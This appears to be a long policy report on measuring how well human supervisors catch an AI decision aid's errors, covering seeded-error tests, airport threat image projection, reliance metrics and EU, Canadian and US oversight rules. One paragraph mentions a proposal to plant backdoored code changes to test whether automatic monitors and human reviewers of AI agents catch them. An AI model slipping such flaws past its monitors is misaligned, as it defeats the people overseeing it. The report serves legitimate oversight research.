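A supervisor whose skill stays the same can fall below the standard when the aid improves. Someone who corrects 60% of an aid's errors and wrongly changes 2% of its correct outputs adds 1.1 percentage points to the accuracy of an aid that is 95% accurate. If the supplier improves the aid to 99%, the same supervisor lowers its accuracy by 1.4 points. This may help explain why people working with an AI often do worse than the AI alone, a result noted in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues,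 2024).

The condition assumes that a supervisor who catches an error also corrects it. This is always true when the only options are "release" and "hold", because rejecting one means choosing the other. But a doctor choosing among 34 skin diseases may correctly reject the aid's diagnosis and then pick another wrong one, so a test should score her final diagnosis as well as whether she rejected the aid's.

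It also assumes that all mistakes cost the same. If a wrong output that gets through costs *M* and a right output that she spoils costs *W*, the condition becomes

(1 − *p*) × *r* × *M* > *p* × *f* × *W*

In the bank example, a missed fraud costs 2,000 and a wrongful hold costs 500. When the program recommends "release", *M* is four times *W*. With a 99% accurate program and a 60% catch rate, the analyst can overrule up to 2.4% of correct recommendations before she does more harm than good. When the program recommends "hold", the costs are reversed. Overruling a correct "hold" lets a fraud through, so the limit falls to about 0.15%. The bank should test the two kinds of recommendation separately, especially as the program may be more accurate on one than the other.

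This condition omits the supervisor's time, which also affects whether a check is worthwhile. A supervisor may improve accuracy by too little to justify her salary.

### How many errors the test needs

Suppose an employer wants evidence that a supervisor catches at least 90% of the aid's errors. A supervisor whose true catch rate is exactly 90% will catch all of *n* seeded errors with probability 0.9^*n*, which is 4.7% for 29 errors. The probability is lower for weaker supervisors. If a supervisor catches all 29, the employer can be 95% confident that her catch rate is at least 90%.

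A test that allows one miss has to be longer. The chance that the same candidate misses at most one error is

0.9^*n* + *n* × 0.1 × 0.9^(*n* − 1)

which first drops below 5% at *n* = 46, so the pass mark is 45 out of 46. To show a catch rate of at least 95%, a candidate needs 59 out of 59.

"95% confident" means that the test will pass no more than one in 20 of the candidates whose true rate is below the standard. Fewer than 95% of those who pass may meet the standard, because if nearly all the candidates are weak, many of those who pass may have been lucky.

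Shorter tests also fail more good candidates, even though all three pass marks below give the same protection against passing someone whose catch rate is under 90%.

| Pass mark | Chance of passing if true catch rate is 90% | If it is 95% | If it is 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **29 of 29** | 5% | 23% | 75% |
| **45 of 46** | 5% | 32% | 92% |
| **59 of 61** | 5% | 41% | 98% |

Retakes weaken that protection. A candidate with a true rate of 90% has about a 13% chance of passing the shortest test at least once in three attempts, and a 38% chance in ten.

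A 90% catch rate is high compared with what research has found. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on different ways of presenting AI advice, participants correctly overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them. An employer could accept a lower catch rate, and catching six out of six errors would be enough to show a rate of at least 60%. But the limit on false overrides would then have to be lower.

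The calculations assume that the seeded errors are a fair sample of the errors she will meet. Twenty-nine versions of the same fault would mostly test whether she knows that fault, so the test should include every important kind of fault.

The errors have to be seeded because waiting for the aid to make 29 mistakes by itself is impractical. If it errs in 2% of cases, that would take about 1,450 cases, and somebody would have to establish the right answer to all of them. For the radiologist whose aid misses a cancer about once every four years, the test would last more than a century.

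### Right outputs belong in the test

A candidate who rejects every output will catch all 29 errors, so the test also has to include correct outputs and limit how many of those she can reject and still pass.

Testing for false overrides can take more cases than testing for missed errors. A candidate who has shown that she catches 90% of the errors of a 95% accurate aid improves on its accuracy if she wrongly overrides fewer than 4.7% of its correct outputs. To show this with 95% confidence, she must accept all of 62 correct outputs. With a 99% accurate aid, the limit is 0.9%, and she must accept about 330 without a mistake. A more accurate aid therefore requires a test with a larger share of cases in which the supervisor should do nothing.

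Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, explains why a catch rate can mislead when it stands alone. It separates two things that affect how many errors a person catches. Sensitivity is how well she can tell wrong outputs from right ones. The criterion is how much evidence she wants before she rejects an output. In the simplest version of the theory,

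sensitivity = *z*(*r*) − *z*(*f*)

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve.

If an aid is 95% accurate, a supervisor who catches 60% of its errors and spoils 3.2% of its right outputs breaks even, meaning the final decisions are about as accurate as the aid alone. Her sensitivity is about 2.1. If her employer demands a 90% catch rate, she can reach it by rejecting outputs on weaker evidence, without becoming better at the job. But the formula implies that she will then spoil about 20% of right outputs, and the final decisions will be about 15 percentage points less accurate than the aid alone.

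*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies the theory to two designs for AI support. Overall performance was equal with both, but the designs changed how much evidence people required and so which errors they made. Expertise in the subject did not prevent this. Two supervisors with the same overall score may therefore need different limits on their work, or different training.

### Fictional weapons in real baggage

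Airports have used seeded errors in live work for more than 20 years. Security screeners search X-ray images of baggage for bombs, guns and knives, which are extremely rare. Threat image projection (TIP) adds fictional ones to the images.

*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes software that inserts a stored X-ray image of a prohibited item into the X-ray images of between 1% and 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and a message immediately shows whether the item was fictional. If it was, she examines the bag again without the inserted item; otherwise, the bag is inspected further. A screener who doesn't respond to a projected image in time sees a message that she missed it.

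The system records a screener's hit rate, the share of fictional threats she finds. In the European Union, a screener whose hit rate falls below a set threshold has to take extra training. Some airports also reward or penalize screeners based on their hit rates.

The largest study of whether these scores mean anything is by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. It covers 1,199,838 fictional threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The researchers first asked how consistently the scores separate better screeners from worse ones. They measured this as reliability, the proportion of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people and not from luck. If a set of images gives reliability *R*, then *k* times as many should give

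*kR* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *R*)

and the airport's data fitted this formula well.

| Reliability | Fictional threats needed per screener (average) | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| **0.7** | 125 | A first indication, or comparing groups |
| **0.8** | 214 | Decisions about an individual, such as extra training |
| **0.9** | 481 | The same, with more certainty |

A screener saw 345 fictional threats in an average half-year, enough for a reliability of 0.8 but not 0.9. These numbers are much larger than 29 because ranking people who are nearly equal takes more errors than ruling out a poor catch rate. Ranking the airport's screeners took even more images as they improved and their scores bunched together near the top.

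The researchers then compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners whose TIP hit rate was one standard deviation higher had odds of passing a covert test that were higher by a little under half. But screeners found 79% of the smuggled items, a lower rate than for the fictional ones. A TIP score is therefore a fair guide to which screeners are better, but a screener who finds 90% of fictional threats probably finds a smaller share of real ones.

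TIP also does not measure everything an employer needs to know about the supervisor of a decision aid. The airport's system counted how many ordinary bags screeners rejected but did not record individual false alarms, and many of the rejected bags broke other rules, such as the limit on liquids. Airports can solve this by showing screeners complete stored images of bags, some with a threat and some without.

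The X-ray machines in the study also had no automatic detection of explosives, so the screeners had no advice to accept or reject. Their scores measure how well they search without advice, which is closer to *u*, the chance of being right alone, than to a catch rate. A bank that copied TIP by slipping fictional frauds into the queue would need to attach a wrong "release" recommendation to each one. In a test plan for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Maguire and Dunn planned to study TIP on a machine that is more like a decision aid. It flags possible explosives in checked baggage, and the screener must tell real threats from false alarms.

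The method is now spreading to the supervision of AI agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, and count how many get past both automatic monitors and human reviewers. This tests the whole chain of checks, but it would not show whether a particular reviewer is competent, because the monitors may have caught the flaws before she saw them.

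### Rare errors

People are less likely to find something when it is rare, even if it is just as visible. Researchers call this the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues described it in visual search experiments, and the title of their 2007 paper calls low prevalence "a stubborn source of errors".

A supervisor who catches 90% of errors in an exam where half the outputs are wrong may catch far fewer at work, where errors are rarer. An exam that mixes 29 errors with 330 correct outputs has an error rate of about 8%, which is more realistic but still eight times that of a 99% accurate aid.

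TIP partly avoids the problem by making threats less rare in the work itself. At the airport studied by Buser and colleagues, fictional threats appeared in 2.9% of images, so a screener would see 29 of them in about 1,000 bags. The fictional threats are meant to keep her alert as well as test her. But her score measures her performance while they are in use, and an airport that switched them off could not assume that she would keep performing as well.

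Seeding errors in live work also makes an aid look worse than it is. If an aid errs in 1% of cases and the employer adds errors to another 3%, the supervisor sees about four times as many errors as the aid makes. She may reasonably trust it less and override more of its correct outputs, so the employer should watch the false override rate. The employer also needs a dependable way to withdraw each seeded error before anyone acts on it, as TIP does by showing the bag again.

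### Candidates who know they are being tested

An exam shows how well a supervisor finds errors when she expects them, which may be better than how well she finds them on a busy day. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a procedure for scientific work that could measure the difference. An expert independently establishes the right answer, keeps one verified copy of the work and plants a known error in another. The results are then compared under a neutral instruction and an explicit instruction to audit the work. If a supervisor finds the error only when told to audit, she has the skill but doesn't use it routinely, so more lessons in the underlying task would probably not help.

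A short exam may also miss the effects of fatigue. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study of working screeners. When the workload was high, their detection of fictional threats declined after ten minutes, which a ten-minute test with a light workload would not have revealed.

Unannounced seeding in live work is more realistic, but people adapt to it. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who knows threats only through TIP may assume a bag is safe once the system shows that it contained no fictional item. She would then dismiss a real bomb that she had correctly suspected. This is one reason they want airports to continue covert tests, which use physical objects as threats and don't notify the screener that they are fictional.

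### Errors that look planted

Seeded errors may also be easier to find than real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 professional screeners examine 600 TIP images. The threat looked artificial in about one image in six, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything around it or appeared to pass through the heel of a shoe. The share was about 45% for images of loose items in a tray, but only 7% for images of bags.

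Threats at an odd angle were easier to find, but those that seemed to pass through other objects were not. Without the odd angles, the airport's miss rate would have risen from 11.7% to an estimated 12.8%. That distortion seems too small to explain why screeners do worse in covert tests. The people who hide real items in those tests may choose harder places.

Screeners can also learn the images. Hit rates at Buser's airport rose over the four years, during which the airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year. The researchers could not tell whether screeners had become better at finding threats or had got used to the images. An employer who reuses the same 29 errors will have the same difficulty interpreting a rising pass rate.

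Realistic errors are harder to produce for an AI system because nobody has a full list of the ways it fails. The aid's past mistakes are probably the best source. But an employer can only collect mistakes that somebody noticed, so even these will tend to be easier to spot than the ones everyone missed.

Employers can compare the test results with errors found later. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that AI companies record the defects found in AI-generated work, what kind of human review the work had received, how serious each defect was and how long it took to find. This record covers natural errors, but only those that someone finds. If supervisors catch 95% of seeded errors but serious defects keep turning up in work they approved, the seeded errors are probably too easy to spot.

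### Finding out why a supervisor failed

The catch rate and the false override rate show whether a supervisor is good enough, but not what she needs to learn. Other measures can help with this. Most require her to answer, see the aid's advice and then answer again.

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) uses two measures of appropriate reliance, both limited to cases where the person and the aid disagree and one of them is right.

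- **Relative self-reliance (RSR)** is the share of cases in which she kept her answer, out of those where she was right at first and the advice was wrong.
- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** is the share in which she switched to the aid's answer, out of those where she was wrong at first and the advice was right.

RSR equals 1 − *m*, where *m* is the chance that wrong advice changes her mind. Her catch rate is therefore roughly *u* × RSR. If *v* is her chance of being right alone on cases the aid gets right, her false override rate is roughly (1 − *v*) × (1 − RAIR).

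Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was normally 86% accurate, but the researchers selected reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. People who saw only its prediction had an RSR of 72% and a RAIR of 30%. When the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced it, RAIR rose to 39%, but RSR did not change significantly.

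Even with an RSR of 72%, the formulas give a catch rate of only about 40%, because these people were right only 55.5% of the time on their own. The false override rate is about 31%. If they behaved the same way with the AI at its normal 86% accuracy, the final decisions would be only about 65% accurate. That estimate assumes they were equally good at the reviews the AI got right and the ones it got wrong. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if a person with the aid does better than the person or the aid alone, and neither group met that condition.

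A change can improve how people respond to right advice but worsen how they respond to wrong advice. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people more likely to accept right advice, but less likely to keep a right answer when the advice was wrong. A simpler measure, the switch fraction, would hide this because it counts how often people adopt the aid's answer, whether or not it is right. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats the switch fraction as a description of how much people rely on AI, and considers it harder to measure whether that reliance is appropriate.

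Guo and colleagues identify two further reasons for a poor result. They use "reliance loss" for overruling the aid too often or too rarely, and "discrimination loss" for overruling it about the right number of times but on the wrong cases. To separate the two, they compare the supervisor with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, and then with one who must also follow the aid as often as she does.

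Supervisor A, an invented example, is right in 90 of her 280 disagreements with the aid. The aid alone is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. The best possible combination of her judgment and the aid's would be right in 990, assuming the details of each case are enough to show who is right. She could fall short of 990 in two different ways.

| | Times she overrules the aid | Times she is right to | Final score | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
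|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Too timid** | 20 | 20 | 920 | 70 | 0 |
| **Poor at choosing** | 90 | 50 | 910 | 0 | 80 |

A supervisor who is too timid might speak up more if she saw evidence of her own accuracy. If she is poor at choosing when to speak up, encouragement won't help, and she needs to learn which cases the aid gets wrong.

Researchers do not yet agree on a standard measure of appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found three competing approaches. They differ, for example, in how they classify a person who is wrong at first, receives wrong advice and still ends with the right answer. One counts this as appropriate reliance, another, Schemmer's, leaves it out, and the third labels it "beneficial under-reliance". Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, and few looked at how reliance changes over time, so their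 scores are a poor guide to what an employer should expect from professionals.

Asking for an answer before showing the advice also changes the behaviour the test is meant to measure. The dermatology study by Xu and colleagues found that people defer less when they have to answer first. If a bank's analysts normally see "release" before they have thought about the payment, a two-step test may overstate how many errors they catch at work. The bank should measure their catch rate with the screens they normally use, and use the two-step version only to find out what went wrong.

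## What do current AI rules require of supervisors?

Most of the main AI rules in Europe and North America require supervisors to have training or competence, but let the employer decide how much is enough and how to check it. None of them requires employers to measure how often supervisors catch a system's errors. Some of the rules apply to everyone who uses AI at work, and others only to the people an employer has chosen to oversee a particular system.

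### General literacy and assigned overseers

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes between the provider of an AI system, which develops it and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it in its work. A hospital that buys a mammogram aid is a deployer. The Act gives deployers two duties to prepare their staff, which an employer could easily confuse.

Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to AI systems in general and to everyone who operates or uses one on an organisation's behalf, including a receptionist who drafts letters with a chatbot. From February 2025, organisations had to do what they could to ensure that these people had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened that duty on 27 July 2026. Organisations must now take measures "to support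 the development of AI literacy", but they don't have to guarantee any specific level for any individual.

According to the regulation's preamble, a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and was a particular burden on smaller firms. The preamble suggests that governments helping employers draw on existing frameworks, such as those for citizens' digital skills and for AI literacy in schools. These frameworks may be sensible starting points for a receptionist, but they will not teach a radiologist where her hospital's mammogram aid fails.

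The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the other duty, which covers only high-risk systems. Under paragraph 2, deployers must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

| | Article 4 | Article 26(2) |
|---|---|---|
| **Systems covered** | AI systems in general | High-risk systems |
| **People covered** | Everyone who operates or uses AI for the organisation | People assigned to oversee the system |
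| **What the employer must do** | Support the development of AI literacy | Choose people with competence, training and authority, and support them |
| **Level** | None guaranteed for any individual | Whatever is "necessary" |
| **Applies from** | February 2025, in weaker form since July 2026 | December 2027 or August 2028 |

A literacy course might make a supervisor harder to mislead, but the evidence for this is weak, so the change to Article 4 probably causes few additional missed errors. The duty in Article 26(2) is more important for a supervisor, because competence to oversee a mammogram aid should include skill at reading mammograms.

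Article 26(2) is also vague. It does not define "necessary" or require a test, so a hospital could claim that a one-hour online course satisfies both duties. An inspector would find this hard to refute without evidence of how the hospital's radiologists perform. Deployers must keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months. But even if the logs record every time a supervisor overruled the aid, nobody can calculate what share of the aid's errors she caught without knowing which outputs were wrong.

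The words "authority" and "support" may matter as much as "training". An analyst who needs her manager's permission to change a recommendation lacks authority. One with forty payments waiting arguably lacks support, and a training course won't shorten her queue.

The bank analyst probably would not benefit from Article 26(2). The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing creditworthiness but excludes detecting financial fraud. Unless her bank's program is high-risk for some other reason, only the weaker duty in Article 4 covers her.

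### What the provider has to make possible

Supervisors also depend on what the provider gives them. The European Commission's *Article 14* contains the Act's rule on human oversight, which requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify safeguards for the deployer to put in place, or do both. The system must reach the deployer in a form that enables the assigned people to:

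- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions and unexpected results
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

The second item uses the term "automation bias". Laws rarely name a psychological effect of this kind, but the duty is modest because it concerns supervisors' awareness of the bias and not their performance. Skitka's students still followed many wrong directives after a briefing on the typical errors. A provider could therefore comply with this item by printing a clear warning in the manual, even if supervisors kept missing a large share of errors.

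Article 14 supports better measures because its requirement that systems be "effectively overseen" is demanding if authorities take it seriously. These measures include a reliable confidence display and a list of known failures that the provider updates with each new version.

However, this division of duties creates a practical difficulty because the provider controls the screen and the instructions, while the deployer sets the queue, the daily targets and the consequences of disagreeing with the aid. A provider could test its interface with rested volunteers who have no other work and find that they catch most errors, but this would show little about how well a radiologist catches errors at the end of a long list of scans.

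### Two people for one match

The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, for example by comparing a face on a security camera with a database. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

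To see what the rule can achieve, suppose each reviewer, working alone, would confirm 40% of the system's false matches and reject 5% of its true ones.

| | One reviewer | Two, with unrelated mistakes | Two, if the second copies the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False matches that get through** | 40% | 16% | 40% |
| **True matches rejected** | 5% | 9.75% | 5% |

The word "separately" is therefore important. Skitka's pairs, who worked side by side, did no better than individuals. But even reviewers who never speak to each other will make some of the same mistakes, because a false match usually involves two people who look alike. The real figure would probably be between 16% and 40%.

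The rule also applies only when the system identifies someone. If the system fails to recognise a person whose photograph is in the database, the two reviewers have no match to examine. The rule therefore guards against commission errors but not omission errors.

The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. These are among the settings where a wrong match can do the most harm, but an urgent search for a suspect may leave no time for a second review.

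### When the European duties begin

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply from August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Type of high-risk system | New date | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Uses listed in Annex III of the Act** | 2 December 2027 | Remote biometric identification, credit scoring |
| **Products under the EU safety laws in Annex I** | 2 August 2028 | AI in medical devices that need outside assessment |

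Many supervisors will wait longer, because the Act exempts older systems until their design changes significantly. The exemption depends on when the first unit of a model reached the EU market. If a provider first sells a mammogram aid in 2027 and never significantly changes it, a private clinic could buy a copy in 2031 and apparently have no obligations to its radiologists under Article 26(2). Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed significantly.

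This exemption is poorly suited to what supervisors need. It gives providers some reason not to update an old model, even when an update would make it more accurate. It is also unclear how much retraining of a model counts as a significant change of design, so two hospitals that use similar aids could have different duties towards their staff.

By August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal protection and can therefore replace parts of the AI Act. It can limit Article 14 in this way, but not Article 26. Factory machinery has moved further out of the Act's reach. By August 2028, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery rules, and these must reflect Article 14 but need not reflect Article 26. A worker who oversees an AI safety component in a machine may therefore get a well-designed stop button, but her employer may have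 no duty under the AI Act to make sure she is competent, though other workplace law may require training.

### A standard still in draft

A technical standard could specify what "effectively overseen" means. Providers that follow a harmonised standard, meaning one whose details the EU has published in its Official Journal, are legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. Germany's standards institute published the English text in August 2026 and took comments until 7 October 2026.

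The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists clauses on testing for automation bias, training material for the people assigned to oversight, overloaded reviewers, and the time available to react. For remote biometric identification, it lists separate clauses on keeping reviewers independent of each other and on their competence. The clauses on awareness of automation bias and on testing for it together take up no more than a page, which leaves little room for a detailed test method.

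The standard may also help providers more than employers. DIN says it is mainly for organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market or into service. A test of whether an interface encourages automation bias would be useful to them, but a hospital would still need to check whether its own radiologists catch errors.

The draft could become a standard quickly. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards bodies, adopted a temporary procedure for delayed AI standards that lets a draft skip the final vote if it does well in the public enquiry. They would then address the enquiry comments in the next version. If they use this procedure for this draft, someone who pointed out in September that the test had no pass level might have to wait until the second edition for a fix.

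ISO/IEC 42105, an international document on the same subject, was also a draft when DIN's *Information technology* (2025) invited comments until February 2026. Its title describes it as guidance, so an employer is unlikely to find a binding standard for supervisors in it.

Under the Omnibus, the Commission must write its own guidance on Articles 14 and 26 and most of the other duties for high-risk systems. The Commission must also publish practical examples of how to comply with Article 4, and a board of national representatives must recommend common objectives for AI literacy. The amended provisions set no deadline for any of these. The guidance on Article 26 matters most for training, because the Commission could use it to explain what evidence of competence an authority will accept.

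### Canada's four levels

Canada's federal government bases its training requirements on the harm a decision could do. Its rules cover systems that make or support administrative decisions, such as whether someone receives a benefit. The government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that the rules also apply to decision aids, where an officer makes the final decision.

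The April 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets requirements according to a system's impact level. A department answers a questionnaire about the system and its effects, and the score places the system at one of four levels.

| Level | Typical effects of a decision | Training for employees | Must a person make the final decision? |
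|---|---|---|---|
| **I** | Reversible and brief | None | No |
| **II** | Probably reversible and short-term | Documentation on how the system works | No |
| **III** | Hard to reverse and ongoing | Documentation, and courses that employees must complete | Yes |
| **IV** | Irreversible and perpetual | Documentation, recurring courses, and a way to verify completion | Yes |

The training must cover the particular system's design, function and implementation, so that employees can "review, explain and oversee its operations". This is more specific than AI literacy. But knowing how the system works does not make an officer good at judging benefit claims, and the requirement does not mention that skill.

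At Level III, a person must make the final decision, and its effects may be hard to reverse, but her department doesn't have to repeat her training or verify that she completed it. Level IV requires both, but the directive doesn't say how often training must be repeated, and proof of completion shows only that an employee finished the course. From Level II upwards, departments normally have to get a qualified expert to review the system, but the directive doesn't require anyone to test the officer who oversees it.

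The directive took full effect for new systems in April 2020 and remains in force. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the government amended it on 24 June 2025 to improve transparency, accountability, testing and monitoring. The main changes listed there do not include training, so the duties in the table may well be the same. The *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which contains the questionnaire, still refers departments to measures for each of the four levels.

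### American federal agencies

The United States has no general counterpart to the AI Act, but the White House Office of Management and Budget instructs federal agencies on using AI. Its memorandum M-25-21, from April 2025, defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must ensure that the people who operate such systems have enough training, assessment and oversight to interpret the output and act on it. They had a year to adopt this and other minimum practices, although an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers.

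The word "assessment" goes further than Article 26(2) because it suggests that someone should check what the operator has learned. The memorandum leaves the assessment's form and standard to each agency. One agency could plant errors and measure how many its operators catch, while another could set ten multiple-choice questions about its AI policy.

### Face searches without a training requirement

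Agencies do not always carry out even simple training requirements. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how seven law enforcement agencies used face recognition services between October 2019 and March 2022. These services compare a photograph, perhaps from a crime scene, with up to billions of others and return possible matches. An investigator must then judge whether any match is right, which makes the service a decision aid.

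GAO's *Facial Recognition Services* (2023) reports that all seven agencies it reviewed began using the services without requiring training in face recognition. The six with available data made about 60,000 searches while they had no such requirement. Some of the people searching may have had training anyway, and GAO counted searches rather than mistaken identifications, so the figure doesn't show how much harm resulted.

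FBI officials told the bureau's privacy and ethics staff that certain employees had to take training before using one of the services. In practice, the FBI only recommended the training, so an outsider reading the internal documents would have wrongly believed that this safeguard existed. Of the 196 employees who had used the service, 10 (about 5%) had completed the training.

By April 2023, two of the seven agencies required training. Three others had stopped using the services, and GAO found that the remaining two had continued without a requirement. Several agencies have changed their practice since then:

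- In December 2023, the FBI made training compulsory for staff who use face recognition services. The training must follow guidance from a scientific working group on facial identification.
- In June 2024, the investigative branch of Immigration and Customs Enforcement began checking that only trained staff could open an account with Clearview AI, one of the commercial services. It reviews the accounts every year.
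- Customs and Border Protection let its two services lapse and told staff to stop using them. It also created a compulsory online course for anyone who plans to use such a service in future.

GAO has closed all its recommendations on training. Three of the audit's ten recommendations, all on privacy, were still open when GAO last reported on them (two in January 2026 and one in June 2025).

These are improvements, particularly the account check, because an investigator who skips the course can't run a search. The Customs course also teaches people to examine and compare faces, the skill the task requires. But the agencies still check only that investigators took the course. Even experienced passport officers accept fraudulent photographs, so completing an online course is weak evidence that an investigator will reject a false match. A test with known false matches would show whether investigators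 reject them, but GAO's recommendations did not call for one.

### California's definition of human involvement

California instead defines when a person's part in a decision is too small to count. Its privacy agency's rules on automated decision-making took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already use the technology have until January 2027 to comply. The rules cover significant decisions about matters such as loans, housing, jobs and health care. A business that lets technology replace or substantially replace a human decision must notify the people affected and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

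A business avoids these duties if a person is genuinely involved. To qualify, that person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

This definition covers what supervisors do on the job, while most of the other rules cover how they are prepared for it. A loan officer who approved a program's recommendation with one click would not qualify, no matter how many courses she had taken. The business would have to show that she looked at the applicant's file.

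The weakness of these rules is that a reviewer can look at the relevant information without noticing an error. The Berlin students who opened every relevant reading and still missed the error would probably have satisfied a California inspector. The rules also give a business a reason to overstate how thoroughly its reviewers are involved, because doing so lets it avoid the duties to notify people and let them opt out.

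### Military systems

The EU's AI Act would not have helped the Patriot crews, because it excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the amendments keep this exclusion, so armed forces have to rely on their own rules.

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense reissued in January 2023. It covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, in which a person chooses the targets. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, and training must teach operators what the system can and cannot do in realistic conditions.

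That last requirement addresses the criticism of the Patriot crews' rote drills. But the directive lets the armed services decide how many of the software's errors an operator must catch before she is ready.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, mentions automation bias by name. The more than 50 governments that have endorsed it agree that people who use or approve the use of military AI should have enough training to understand its limits, make judgements suited to the context and reduce the risk of automation bias. Including people who approve its use is helpful because it covers senior officers who never operate the system themselves. However, the declaration is not legally binding and has no mechanism for checking whether governments provide any training.

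### Tests, pass levels and renewal

Few of these texts require employers to test supervisors at all, and none sets a catch rate or a limit on false overrides. A general law could hardly set one number for every aid, since a limit that suited a mammogram aid would not suit a system for benefit claims. But that difficulty does not explain why most of the texts don't require testing.

| Text | Status | Test for supervisors | Pass level | Renewal interval |
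|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, Article 4** | Applies since February 2025, weakened July 2026 | None | Expressly none for individuals | None |
| **EU AI Act, Article 14** | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | None | None | None |
| **EU AI Act, Article 26(2)** | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | None | "Necessary" competence, undefined | None |
| **Canada's directive (April 2023 text)** | In force, amended June 2025 | None, but proof of completion at Level IV | None | Recurring courses at Level IV, no interval |
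| **US memorandum M-25-21** | Issued April 2025 | Assessment, in a form the agency chooses | Set by the agency | Set by the agency |
| **California's privacy rules** | Effective January 2026, with compliance by January 2027 for existing uses | None | Must know how to interpret the output | None |
| **US Directive 3000.09** | Reissued January 2023 | No specific test | None | No fixed interval |
| **Political Declaration on military AI** | Launched 2023, not binding | None | "Sufficient" understanding, undefined | None |

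## What should a qualification standard require?

Current AI rules leave it to employers and professional bodies to decide what a supervisor must prove before anyone relies on her check. Some people would start by licensing supervisors, and some by redesigning the job. Others would stop relying on human review until somebody has shown that it works.

### Licensing supervisors

An airline can't let someone fly a plane just because she has read the manual, and the case for licensing people who supervise decision aids is that their work needs similar care. A bank analyst may approve thousands of payments a year, and she can't catch fraud she doesn't know how to recognise. A licence would also let her refuse to approve the output of a system she had not qualified on, and her employer could not replace her with someone cheaper and untrained. Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards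 for users' understanding of automated systems, though they also want developers to explain those systems clearly.

But licensed people still make these mistakes, partly because of their equipment. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots let the aircraft stall, and all 228 people on board died. As Elish recounts in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the controls did not let either pilot feel what the other was doing. The stall warning also stopped when the aircraft's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading. It started again whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct way to recover from the stall.

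### Redesigning the job

Cases like this support putting design and workload first, as do the experiments in which people missed more errors when they had other tasks or when rejecting a suggestion meant extra work. An employer can quickly shorten a queue or add a "hold" button, and the change helps every supervisor, including those who have forgotten their training.

A better display can't supply knowledge that the supervisor lacks. Many employers also buy their decision aids from a supplier and can't change the display, but they control the queue, the targets and who does the job, so they can still act on workload and skill.

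### Asking for proof first

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, rejects the assumption behind both proposals, that human review will work if someone prepares it properly. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on such oversight and found that none required a test of people working with the algorithm before an agency adopted it. He argues that most research shows people can't reliably do what these policies require. American judges, for example, often overrode advice to release defendants, which raised detention rates. Police in London judged face recognition matches to be correct at three times the actual rate.

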